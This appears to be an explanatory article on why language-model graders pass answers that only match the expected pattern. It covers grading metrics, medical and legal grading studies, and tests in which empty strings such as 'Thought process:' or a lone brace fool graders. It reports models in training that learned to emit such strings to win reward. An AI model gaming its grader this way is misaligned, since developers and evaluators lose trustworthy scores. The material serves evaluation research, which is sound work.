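# Why language-model graders reward answers that match the expected pattern, and how to tell sound reasoning from a surface match

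## What is a grading model, and what does it mean to pass an answer for the wrong reason?

A grading model, or grader, is a language model that scores answers from students or other language models. Researchers also call it an LLM (large language model) judge, a verifier or a generative reward model. Graders spread because they are inexpensive and can handle paraphrase. The older ways of marking free text are to use experts, who are slow and expensive, or a program that looks for an expected string, which fails correct answers that are worded differently.

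A grading model sometimes passes an answer that states the expected conclusion, uses the expected terms or looks like a worked solution, even though its argument is missing or wrong. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the grader is given, what it outputs, and how people use the result.

### The grading call

One can write each use of a grader as a function:

(verdict, rationale) = g(question, standard, response)

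The response is the answer being graded. The standard is either a reference answer, which whoever runs the evaluation takes as correct, or a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points. The verdict, the output that counts, is a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two answers. The rationale is the grader's written reasons for its verdict, and many graders produce none. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a slightly more general version, in which the reference is optional and the outputs can also include suggestions for improving the answer.

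In practice g is a language model plus a prompt, and the wording of the prompt settles what a pass means. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Graders*, a page of documentation for developers, supplies a reference and a model's answer and asks for a score of 1 if the two match exactly, 0.5 if they are somewhat similar in meaning and 0 otherwise. The prompt leaves out the question altogether, and nothing in it asks whether the answer's argument holds. (OpenAI is now retiring this feature.)

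Graders that work without a reference answer have to rely on what the model learned in training, which is risky where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers*, Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus (2023) tested ChatGPT with and without a reference answer on two university exams. In one prompt ChatGPT rated a student's answer to the question, and in the other it rated how close the student's answer came to the teacher's. They left the question out of the second prompt because, when it was included, ChatGPT sometimes neglected the teacher's answer despite being told to compare the student's answer with it.

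Another choice is whether the grader scores one answer or compares two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that comparison scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the grader changes. Li and colleagues point out that the two methods can also disagree, since a grader may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 but prefer the second in a direct comparison. Scoring a single answer is the more demanding way to judge reasoning, because a grader can prefer one diagnosis to another even when both are badly argued. A mark on a single solution depends on whether its logic holds and whether steps are missing, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes of student mathematics.

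### What people use the grades for

Most published grades are reported as benchmark scores, the share of a system's answers that pass. For example, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) assessed 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows in reply to health questions. The rubrics contained 41,180 criteria, 28,962 for content that should appear and 12,218 for content that should not. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, checked each criterion in a separate call, which is more grading than any team of doctors would do for one study. To validate the grader, the researchers compared it with 6,200 grades by physicians and obtained a macro-F1 of 0.707. Macro-F1 averages the grader's performance on "met" and "not met" criteria, and 1 is perfect.

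Teachers use graders to mark student work, or to get a second opinion on their own marks, which is the use Schneider and colleagues had in mind. The remaining large use is training, where a developer can feed the verdict back to the model being trained as a reward, so that it produces more of whatever scored well. If the grader wrongly passes an answer during training, the model becomes more likely to produce similar answers.

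### Two texts that both go by the name of reasoning

Here, "reasoning" can refer to two texts. The justification is the reasoning inside the answer, such as a student's argument from symptoms to diagnosis. The rationale is what the grader writes to explain its verdict.

A grader can be asked to assess the justification in an answer without writing a rationale of its own. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that asks whether an answer is correct and also gives correct reasoning, and allows only "yes" or "no" in reply. A grader could also write a page of rationale about a two-word answer that contains no justification. So the claim that a grader "uses reasoning" is ambiguous. It may mean that the grader examines the argument in the answer, or only that it writes some text before giving a score, which doesn't guarantee that it examines the argument.

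### Four kinds of answer

In an invented case, a 45-year-old woman is short of breath and has sudden chest pain that gets worse when she breathes in. She got off a long flight two days ago, her left calf is swollen, and her chest X-ray is clear. The reference answer is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lung.

| Conclusion | Justification | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Pulmonary embolism. A swollen calf after a long flight suggests a clot in a leg vein. If part of it reached the lung, that would explain sudden pain on breathing with a clear X-ray. |
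| Right | Unsound | Pulmonary embolism. The chest X-ray is clear, and a clear X-ray proves that a clot is blocking an artery in the lung. |
| Wrong | Sound | A swollen calf after a long flight suggests a clot in a leg vein, and part of it has probably reached the lung. Diagnosis: deep vein thrombosis. |
| Wrong | Unsound | Heart attack. A swollen calf is the typical sign of a blocked coronary artery. |

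"Sound" here means that the statements are true and together support the conclusion. Diagnosis is probabilistic, so a sound justification does not guarantee a right conclusion. In the table, the sound argument leads to a wrong conclusion because of a slip in naming the clot. The answer gives deep vein thrombosis, which is the clot in the leg, instead of the name for the clot in the lung. A conclusion could also be wrong because the case description left out a decisive fact.

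The troublesome answer treats a clear X-ray as proof of a clot. Plain X-rays are often clear in patients with pulmonary embolism, but they are often clear in healthy people too. The answer still reaches the same conclusion as the reference and uses the right vocabulary. Such agreement in conclusion, terms or form is a surface match. The well-argued answer has it too, so a grader that responds only to the surface match cannot tell the two answers apart.

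Schneider and colleagues found something similar in 2023. They added remarks about other clustering methods to a student's answer on data analysis, once with the word "minimum" and once with "maximum" in the same place. ChatGPT rated the two versions equally, even though they contradict each other.

A mathematical solution can reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies examples from a small model's output. In one type, the error doesn't affect the answer. For example, the model computes x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x. In another, the model divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and the answer is still correct because x turns out to be 2. The most suspicious type is the "miracle step", where disconnected or invalid lines lead abruptly to the correct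 result. These faults are not equally serious, and many teachers would take off a mark for the unchecked division but give no credit for a miracle step.

Passing such answers is a mistake only if the grade is meant to certify reasoning. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model's benchmark score depends on the wording of the question. For one multiple-choice science test, they told their grader to "Ignore all explanation" and match the final answer. Under that instruction, passing the X-ray answer would be correct. Grading of this kind can also make scores depend less on wording. On another science test, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy across twelve wordings was 0.28 with the older automatic scoring and 0.005 with a grader.

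Such a score can mislead anyone who reads it as evidence that a model can reason about patients. A doctor who thinks a clear X-ray proves a clot will diagnose this patient correctly but misdiagnose the next one who has a clear X-ray and no clot. If the grade is meant to predict performance on the next patient, or to show a student whether the argument works, the unsound answer should fail. The prompt in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* sets that stricter standard. By that standard, only the response in the table with a correct conclusion and a sound justification, one of four, would deserve a "yes".

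### How high agreement can hide the fault

When a grade is meant to certify reasoning, a grader can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed answers that the grader passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound answers that it fails. Papers in this field often use "false positive" for one or the other, and *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* uses it for the flawed answers themselves.

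Most evaluations of graders start from a simpler number, the share of answers on which grader and experts agree. If p is the share of sound answers in the test set, then

agreement = p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false acceptance rate).

The second term carries little weight when unsound answers are rare. Take a grader that passes 95% of sound answers and 60% of unsound ones, and try it on two sets of 100 answers. (The fractions are averages.)

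| | 90 sound, 10 unsound | 50 sound, 50 unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers that pass | 85.5 | 47.5 |
| Unsound answers that pass | 6 | 30 |
| Unsound answers that fail | 4 | 20 |
| Agreement with experts | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Unsound share of all passes | 6.6% | 38.7% |

On the first set the grader looks respectable, although it passes most of the unsound answers. A program that passed all 100 answers unread would agree with the experts slightly more often, at 90%. On the second set the same grader agrees with the experts about two times in three, and about 39% of the answers it passes are unsound. The comparison assumes that the two error rates stay the same when the mix of answers changes. That is a strong assumption, because real graders may well judge some models' answers more accurately than others'.

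The numbers in that example are invented, but Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found something worse in practice. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether the feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the items were invalid, so a grader with exactly those rates would still agree with the experts on about 91% of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. By the same arithmetic, its agreement would be about 82%, so anyone choosing a grader by agreement would have rejected the one that was best at catching invalid feedback.

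Other measures help to varying degrees. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested graders on trivia questions and found that some with over 90% agreement still gave a model a total more than 10 points away from the human one. They recommend Scott's pi, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, is about 0.37 for the invented grader on the first set, low enough to raise suspicion given that 1 would be perfect. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found a similar gap with real school science answers, where agreement on correct versus incorrect was 76% but kappa was 0.51.

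But chance-corrected measures still depend on the mix of sound and unsound answers. With 99 sound answers and one unsound, the same invented grader has a kappa of about 0.11. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore prefer the average of the share of sound answers that pass and the share of unsound answers that fail. For the invented grader, this average is 67.5% whatever the mix. They also show that macro-F1, the measure used in the study of Google's health summaries, depends on the mix. A macro-F1 of 0.707 also does not show how many of the grader's errors were false acceptances.

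The same two error rates distort benchmark scores. If a share x of a model's answers is sound, the invented grader will on average pass 0.60 + 0.35x of all its answers. A model with no sound answers scores 60%, and a true gap of 20 points between two models shrinks to 7. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a milder case, with 30% false acceptance and 10% false rejection, in which the grader overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below 75%. For the invented grader the threshold is about 92%, so nearly every model would look better than it is, and the weakest would gain the most.

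Automatic scoring ran into this problem long before language models. Computer scoring of essays began in 1966 with Project Essay Grade. Perelman recounts in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that advocates first defended such programs by their agreement with human graders, but this turned out not to be enough. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) ran 106,239 computer-generated essays through e-rater, the essay scorer of the American testing company ETS. Every essay was grammatical nonsense full of rare words, yet most received a 4 or a 5 out of 6.

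## Do graders pass answers that contain no reasoning at all?

Some graders do, and in 2025 a few widely used ones did so most of the time. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on responses with far less content than the essays that fooled e-rater, which were at least written in grammatical sentences. A response might be only a colon or the words "Thought process:". Such a response contains neither a justification nor a conclusion, so it should fail even under the lenient standard that counts only the final answer.

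### How the test worked

Zhao and colleagues used ten responses. Four contain no words: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are phrases that normally come before a solution, namely "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and counterparts of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers had first noticed such phrases when a model they were training began writing little else instead of answering questions, because its grader kept rewarding it for them.

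They paired each of the ten responses with every question in five benchmarks that come with reference answers. Two cover general knowledge and reasoning: Multi-subject RLVR, with 6,000 questions, and a sample of 5,000 from NaturalReasoning. The other three are mathematical: GSM8K (1,319 questions of school arithmetic), MATH (5,000 harder school problems) and AIME (933 problems from an American competition). Each grader therefore gave 182,520 verdicts on 18,252 questions. If one of the benchmarks were a set of medical cases, the grader would see the description of the woman with chest pain, the reference answer "pulmonary embolism", and "Thought process:" as the answer to be marked.

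All the general-purpose models received the same prompt, with instructions to compare only the final answer with the reference. They had to reply with one word, YES if the two matched in meaning and NO if they did not or if the response was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Three specialised graders, trained to compare answers with references, received their own default prompts. Because the right verdict is always NO, every YES is a false acceptance, and the researchers could score the test without human labels.

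| Grader | Average false acceptance | Worst case | Response and benchmark in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| Llama-3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
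| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% | blank space, NaturalReasoning |

The average weights all fifty combinations of response and benchmark equally, and the worst case is the highest of the fifty. A model that replied "Let's solve this problem step by step." to every question in GSM8K would score 91% with Qwen2.5-72B as its grader, 54% with GPT-4o, 37% with o1 and 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

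Small changes in the response made a large difference. On GSM8K, GPT-4o passed a colon on 24.4% of the questions but a comma on only 0.3%, and it passed "Solution" on 40.1% but the Spanish counterpart on 1.9%. These gaps are far too large to be sampling error, since the standard error is below two percentage points even on AIME, the smallest benchmark. Graders were also vulnerable on different benchmarks. Averaged over the ten responses, o1 passed 17.6% on GSM8K and 0.4% on AIME, while Claude 4 Sonnet passed 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. Testing only a couple of empty responses on one benchmark could easily make an unsafe grader look safe.

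The averages don't measure how often a grader passes empty answers in general, because Zhao and colleagues picked phrases they already had reason to suspect. They found those phrases in a training run where Qwen2.5-72B was the grader, so the choice probably accounts for part of that model's 66.8%. It doesn't explain the results for the other graders, and it has little bearing on the blank space, which can occur by accident, for instance when a call to a model fails and returns nothing. GPT-4o passed a blank space on 35.9% of GSM8K questions. A line of code can reject blank answers before the grader sees them, but it is much harder to list every empty phrase in advance.

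Another group found the same weakness at about the same time. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested math graders on a range of responses, including empty symbols and gibberish, which a model had discovered by itself during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a later review of 58 studies, gives the highest rate from those tests as 77.9%. The tests also included prefixes written to deceive the grader, so that figure is not directly comparable with the ones in the table.

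### High agreement with human labels did not reveal the fault

Zhao and colleagues also tested most of these graders in the ordinary way. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer 500 questions, 100 from each benchmark. Five of the researchers then marked the answers by hand, with search engines but without language models, and took the majority verdict as correct. They compared each grader's verdicts with these labels using Cohen's kappa:

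kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two markers would agree if each kept their own pass rate but chose which answers to pass at random. If both pass half the answers, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.9 means they agree on 95% of the answers.

Graders with similar kappas accepted empty responses at very different rates. GPT-4o (kappa 0.90) wrongly accepted an average of 14.6% of them, Multi-sub RM (0.91) accepted 1.1%, and Qwen2.5-72B (0.88) accepted 66.8%. Llama-3 70B and Omni-Judge both had a kappa of 0.81, but Llama-3 70B accepted 80.6% and Omni-Judge 14.3%. General-Verifier had one of the lowest kappas, 0.70, yet accepted fewer empty responses than GPT-4o did.

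There are no kappas for o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, but Zhao and colleagues tested both on VerifyBench, a public test of graders that work from reference answers. o1 graded 95.7% of items correctly and Claude 4 Sonnet 95.0%. The rule-based program in the same comparison, math-verify, got only 67.0% right, but it would not pass an answer consisting only of a colon, because it looks for the reference answer.

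The ordinary test missed this large failure because its 500 answers were real attempts. The model that wrote them was instructed to finish with "Therefore, the answer is" and then its final answer, so few of the responses, if any, can have been empty. Even if five had been empty, Qwen2.5-72B would have passed three or four of them at its average rate, and its agreement with the human labels would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

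This is partly the problem of rare failures described earlier, but balancing the test set does not solve it, because balanced accuracy covers only the kinds of wrong answer the test set includes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B as a grader on 1,000 real attempts by a small model, half of them right and half wrong. Its balanced accuracy was 0.987. With the same prompt, on 471 other maths problems, it passed the answer "Thought process:" 86% of the time and a lone opening brace, "{", 69% of the time.

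In 2024, Thakur and colleagues tested graders on real answers to trivia questions and on four sets of dummy answers. One set copied the reference answers word for word, so all of it should have passed. In the other three, the answer was always "Yes", always "Sure", or always a repetition of the question, so all should have failed. The graders usually rejected the repeated question but were worse at rejecting "Yes" and "Sure". Llama-2 70B in particular passed many dummy answers, although its Scott's pi on real answers was a fairly respectable 0.69, compared with 0.88 for the best graders in the study. Some graders also failed answers that were identical to the reference.

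Thakur and colleagues suggest that when a response is unrelated to the question, a grader may mistake one of the reference answers for the text it is supposed to judge, and so mark it correct. They did not test this. They did use the real answers to fit a model in which a grader reaches the right verdict with some fixed probability and otherwise guesses. They estimated the probability that a guess is a pass at 0.99 for Llama-2 70B and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo. This fits with the dummy-answer results, since a grader that usually guesses "pass" will pass most answers it cannot assess.

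### Larger graders were not reliably safer

The false acceptance rate did not fall steadily as models grew. Zhao and colleagues tested seven versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). The rate was lowest in the smallest model, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The pattern was similar on all five benchmarks.

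The smallest model's low rate of false acceptances doesn't show that it grades well. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.10, barely better than chance, and a grader can avoid false acceptances by failing most answers. The rise in false acceptances among the largest models is harder to dismiss. The 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions all had a kappa of 0.88, so measuring agreement with human labels did not reveal that the two larger ones were easier to fool.

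Zhao and colleagues offer a hypothesis for each stage. They suggest that the smallest model compares the texts literally, the next two respond to loose similarity in meaning, and the middle sizes can make the comparison properly. They think the largest models tend to solve the question themselves and then check the reference against their own solution rather than against the response. Only this last hypothesis has any experimental support, since false acceptances fell when the researchers removed the question from the prompt.

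Zhao and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models make the best graders, but it would be wrong to extend that beyond the Qwen2.5 family. Llama-3 8B is about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, yet it passed six times as many empty responses, almost as many as Llama-3 70B. Even within the Qwen2.5 family the advice looks fragile, because Qwen2.5-7B looked safe only under some conditions. The average share of empty responses it passed rose from 12.6% to 40.4% when Zhao and colleagues let it reason first and take a majority vote. For the response "Thought process:", they had measured pass rates between 3.9% and 24.2%, depending on the benchmark, while Lyu and colleagues found 86% with a different prompt and different problems.

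A grader's training may matter more than its size. Lyu and colleagues also tested xVerify-0.5B-I, a specialised grader with half a billion parameters. It passed each of their 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of the problems, and its balanced accuracy on real attempts was 0.985.

### Graders released in 2026

All the graders in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published the same ten-response test on the leading commercial models of 2026. Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers studies up to September 2026, still rely on the 2025 rates when they discuss contentless answers. The figures for o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet are therefore weak evidence of whether their successors pass such answers more or less often.

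There is a partial rerun on open models. In November 2026 Lyu and colleagues included two Qwen models released that year in their test on 471 maths problems. Their prompt left out the question and told the grader to reject nonsensical answers, such as a random string. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning. Three of their graders can be compared under the same prompt:

| Grader | Passed "{" | Passed "Thought process:" |
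|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 0% | 1.5% |

Qwen3.8-27B has a nearly clean result. It passed only "Thought process:" and the word "True", the latter on 0.4% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has almost none of the earlier weakness to "Thought process:", but it passes a single brace more often than the 2024 model did, and Lyu and colleagues don't explain why. A developer who had tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B only with the best-known phrase from 2025 would have seen a false acceptance rate of about 3% and had no reason to test other strings.

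## Do graders pass wrong or unsupported answers when they have been given the right one?

Yes, though how often depends on the grader and on what it has to score. A wrong diagnosis followed by a page of medical argument contains a lot that a grader might credit, unlike an empty response, and is much closer to what graders see in practice. *CLEXEVAL* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave four graders 142 medical answers that experts had failed, each with the correct diagnosis. The graders passed between 48% and 100% of the answers.

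### Making the cases harder by removing clues

Four clinicians chose 40 published case reports of rare conditions. For each case, they ranked the clues that most strongly supported the correct diagnosis or ruled out its main rivals, and prepared five versions of the report. The first was the full report, in which the diagnosis could appear by name. Level 0 left out only the name. Level 1 also left out the strongest clue, and Level 2 removed or blurred the two strongest. Level 3 removed or generalised the major clues, such as the patient's age, the timing of symptoms and findings specific to the disease.

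GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small model specialised in medicine, each diagnosed all 200 versions. Each output had a thinking section followed by a final response. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the 400 outputs on seven criteria, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The criteria included the accuracy of the diagnosis, the use of evidence, the clarity of the writing and the quality of the differential reasoning, meaning how well the answer weighs alternative diagnoses. Each output received two scores per criterion, for a total of 5,600 scores.

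Removing clues made the diagnoses much worse but hardly affected the writing. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the full reports to 32.5% at Level 3, where the experts still gave its communication an average of 0.881. Many of the answers were therefore well written but wrong, which makes them useful for testing whether graders reward surface matches.

An output counted as a failure if the experts gave it 0.25 or less on any criterion. A grader passed a failure if it scored the output 0.75 or more, so a score of 0.5 still counted as catching the problem. The 142 failures are fewer than the 186 wrong final diagnoses that Ajmal M. and colleagues count elsewhere, presumably because the experts gave partial credit to some wrong diagnoses. These 142 should therefore be fairly clear failures.

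### Graders caught wrong diagnoses more easily than bad reasoning

Each grader received the case, the scoring rubric, the complete output and the correct diagnosis. A few of their replies were unusable, so the totals differ slightly.

| Grader | Failures passed | Rate | Rates on single criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 47.9% | 15.5% of wrong diagnoses, 97.0% of faulty differential reasoning |
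| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80 of 141 | 56.7% | 33.3% of faulty reasoning, 100% of poor communication |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 126 of 142 | 88.7% | 81.0% of wrong diagnoses |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 | 100% | 100% on almost every criterion |

The most informative result is that GPT-4o-mini passed fewer than one in six wrong diagnoses but nearly all of the faulty differential reasoning. Its overall pass rate of 47.9% is therefore a poor guide to how it grades either kind of error.

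A likely explanation is that the reference answer contained only a conclusion. A grader can see that "duodenal atresia" differs from "pyloric atresia", but it can't work out from the name of the right disease which alternatives a careful doctor would have considered. In the invented case, the words "pulmonary embolism" wouldn't help a grader spot the faulty X-ray argument either.

Some of the faults were probably omissions, which are harder to notice than false statements. The rubric gives 0 for differential reasoning to an answer that offers a single diagnosis without justification, and the experts noted that HuatuoGPT often settled early on one wrong diagnosis. But the DeepSeek grader passed only a third of the faulty reasoning with the same information, so the lack of a reference for the reasoning can't be the only reason faulty reasoning passed.

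The test contained no sound answers, so it measured only false acceptance. This limitation matters most for HuatuoGPT, which may give high marks to any medical text. Ajmal M. and colleagues also report that HuatuoGPT favors its own outputs, because it gave them an average score of 0.882 while the other graders gave them 0.786. But a grader that gives high scores to all outputs would show the same gap.

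### The right name in the wrong place

The paper's main example is a five-day-old boy who had vomited since birth and had not passed stool. The correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a closed stomach outlet. HuatuoGPT answered duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along, in the first part of the small intestine. It wrote in its thinking section that both conditions seemed plausible, but then stated that the operation had confirmed duodenal atresia, which contradicts the reference diagnosis. The experts gave the diagnosis 0 and the automated graders gave it 1.

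Ajmal M. and colleagues attribute such passes to the confident and orderly writing. Alternatively, a grader might have accepted one condition for the other because they have similar names and lie close together in the body. Or it might have looked for the reference diagnosis anywhere in the output and found it in the thinking section.

That last possibility matters because the thinking section of a wrong diagnosis often contained the correct one. The researchers used a program to check all the wrong diagnoses for this, and found the correct name in the thinking sections of 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's failures and 44.0% of HuatuoGPT's. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for each version.

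| Version of the case | GPT-4o-mini: wrong diagnoses (of 40) | With the right name in the thinking | HuatuoGPT: wrong diagnoses (of 40) | With the right name in the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 2 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Level 0 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 7 |
| Level 1 | 15 | 8 | 21 | 9 |
| Level 2 | 28 | 20 | 23 | 11 |
| Level 3 | 27 | 17 | 31 | 10 |
| All | 86 | 59 | 100 | 44 |

The first row is weak evidence, since the full report could contain the diagnosis and the model might only have repeated it. Leaving that row out hardly changes the totals, which become 68% and 41%. The check also doesn't separate a model that nearly chose the right diagnosis from one that listed it among five others and dismissed it. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini also answered duodenal atresia, but its thinking section never mentions pyloric atresia.

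A grader that scanned for the right name, passing every wrong diagnosis with that name in the thinking section and no others, would pass 103 of 186, or 55%. GPT-4o-mini passed 15.5% of wrong diagnoses and Llama-3.1-8B passed 81.0%, so simple scanning fits neither well. GPT-4o-mini must usually have failed wrong diagnoses even when the name was there, and Llama-3.1-8B probably passed many outputs that never contained it. This comparison is rough because the 142 failures are not the same set as the 186 wrong diagnoses.

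Ajmal M. and colleagues did not test the idea. They knew which outputs contained the right name and which ones each grader had passed, but they don't report separate pass rates for outputs with and without the name. A stronger test would be to delete the name from the thinking section and grade the output again. Until someone does that, it seems sensible to show a grader only the final response when it is scoring the diagnosis.

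These rates may not apply to the best graders of late 2026. Three of the four graders have only about 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. The failures come from two answering models and at most 40 cases, all chosen for being rare and complicated. If the 142 outputs were independent, the margin of error on GPT-4o-mini's 47.9% would be about 8 percentage points. The real margin is wider because one case can contribute up to ten outputs.

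### A legal exam with a fuller answer key

A Polish experiment with a stronger grader, GPT-4o, gives some reason to doubt that graders do better when the reference covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik (a Polish model with 11 billion parameters) write the judgment for the 2025 exam. The official committee marked the results, and then GPT-4o marked them using criteria and maximum points from the committee's documents.

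GPT-4o also received a numbered list of correct answers with the relevant articles of law. According to this list, the appeal arrived on time, the fee paid was too high, and the appellant should win because the public buyer ought to have asked for a missing document under Article 107(2) of the procurement law.

| Judgment by | Marked by | Legal provisions (30) | Analysis of facts (30) | Style and language (10) | Total (100) |
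|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Committee | 0 | 5 | 7 | 37 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 27 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Committee | 0 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 27 | 8 | 90 |
| Bielik | Committee | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 25 | 8 | 85 |

The totals include two further criteria. To pass, candidates need at least 50 points and must make no fundamental errors. All three judgments therefore failed, but GPT-4o would have put them all far above the threshold.

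Claude's judgment comes closest to a right conclusion with an unsound justification. The committee found the ruling largely correct, but the judgment cited articles that do not exist, misread Article 107(3) and contradicted itself. GPT-4o gave it the highest mark of the three. Bielik's judgment had hardly any justification. It repeated provisions printed in the exam case without interpreting them, but it too received 28 out of 30 for its use of the law.

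The two sets of marks were close on style, at least for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but very far apart on law and facts. Committee members said the judgments had looked convincing to them too at first glance, and that they noticed the faults on closer reading. According to Karp and colleagues, GPT-4o's written feedback dealt mostly with surface features.

Three judgments on one case, marked by one grader, are a very small sample. The committee also knew that the candidates were language models, which may have made it harsher, although its members denied this. Harshness could explain part of the gap in the totals, but not why GPT-4o scored the judgments within 5 points of each other when the committee scored the best 29 points above the worst.

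### Some graders are too strict

Other medical evaluations have found the opposite fault. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), covers 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Among the studies that compared graders with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. The more useful studies also report whether the graders were too lenient or too harsh.

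*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five graders before choosing one. The test used 6,853 criteria from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics. Physicians had already judged whether each answer met its criterion, and had marked 77% as met. The larger open models were almost always right about the criteria that physicians had marked as met, but they often marked unmet criteria as met too.

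GPT-5 was too strict. It marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, so it must have rejected at least about a quarter of the criteria they accepted. The developers chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which was only 3.8 points below the physicians. A similar pass rate proves little by itself, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. A grader that accepted 40% of the unmet criteria and rejected 17% of the met ones would have the same pass rate. But the developers found that gpt-oss-120b did clearly better than the lenient models on unmet criteria, which is stronger evidence that it was reading the answers critically.

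The most favourable evidence on diagnosis comes from a hospital in Johannesburg, reported in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026). Panels of two specialists had diagnosed 300 real cases and scored 330 diagnoses by language models and ward doctors on a scale from 1 to 5. The study then averaged the scores of a "jury" of three graders from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, all much more capable than those in CLExEval. The jury scored the same diagnoses about one point lower on average than the specialists did.

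The researchers also checked how often the jury wrongly accepted dangerous diagnoses. Of the diagnoses that the specialists considered a serious risk to the patient, the jury rated 4.2% at least three points safer than the specialists had. A second set of human panels, which re-scored 30 diagnoses from the same written information as the jury, did so for 16.7%.

The 4.2% rate is far below CLExEval's 48% to 100%, but the two measures differ. A three-point error is large on a five-point scale, and a jury that marks everything down by about a point will rarely make one. The human comparison is also weak, because only some of the 30 re-scored diagnoses can have been high-risk. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that language models always grade wrong diagnoses leniently.

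One of the jury's few severe errors resembles the failures in CLExEval. The specialists considered an answer dangerous because its differential diagnosis at admission was wrong. The jury's explanation focused on the final diagnosis, which was correct, and overlooked the risk.

### Does a high correlation rule out surface matching?

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used the same jury to support a much stronger claim. It compared ten models on the 300 Johannesburg cases to find out whether they reasoned like physicians or only matched patterns. Across 3,033 answers, the scores for diagnosis and for clinical reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean they ranked the answers identically. The two scores never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching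 diagnosis".

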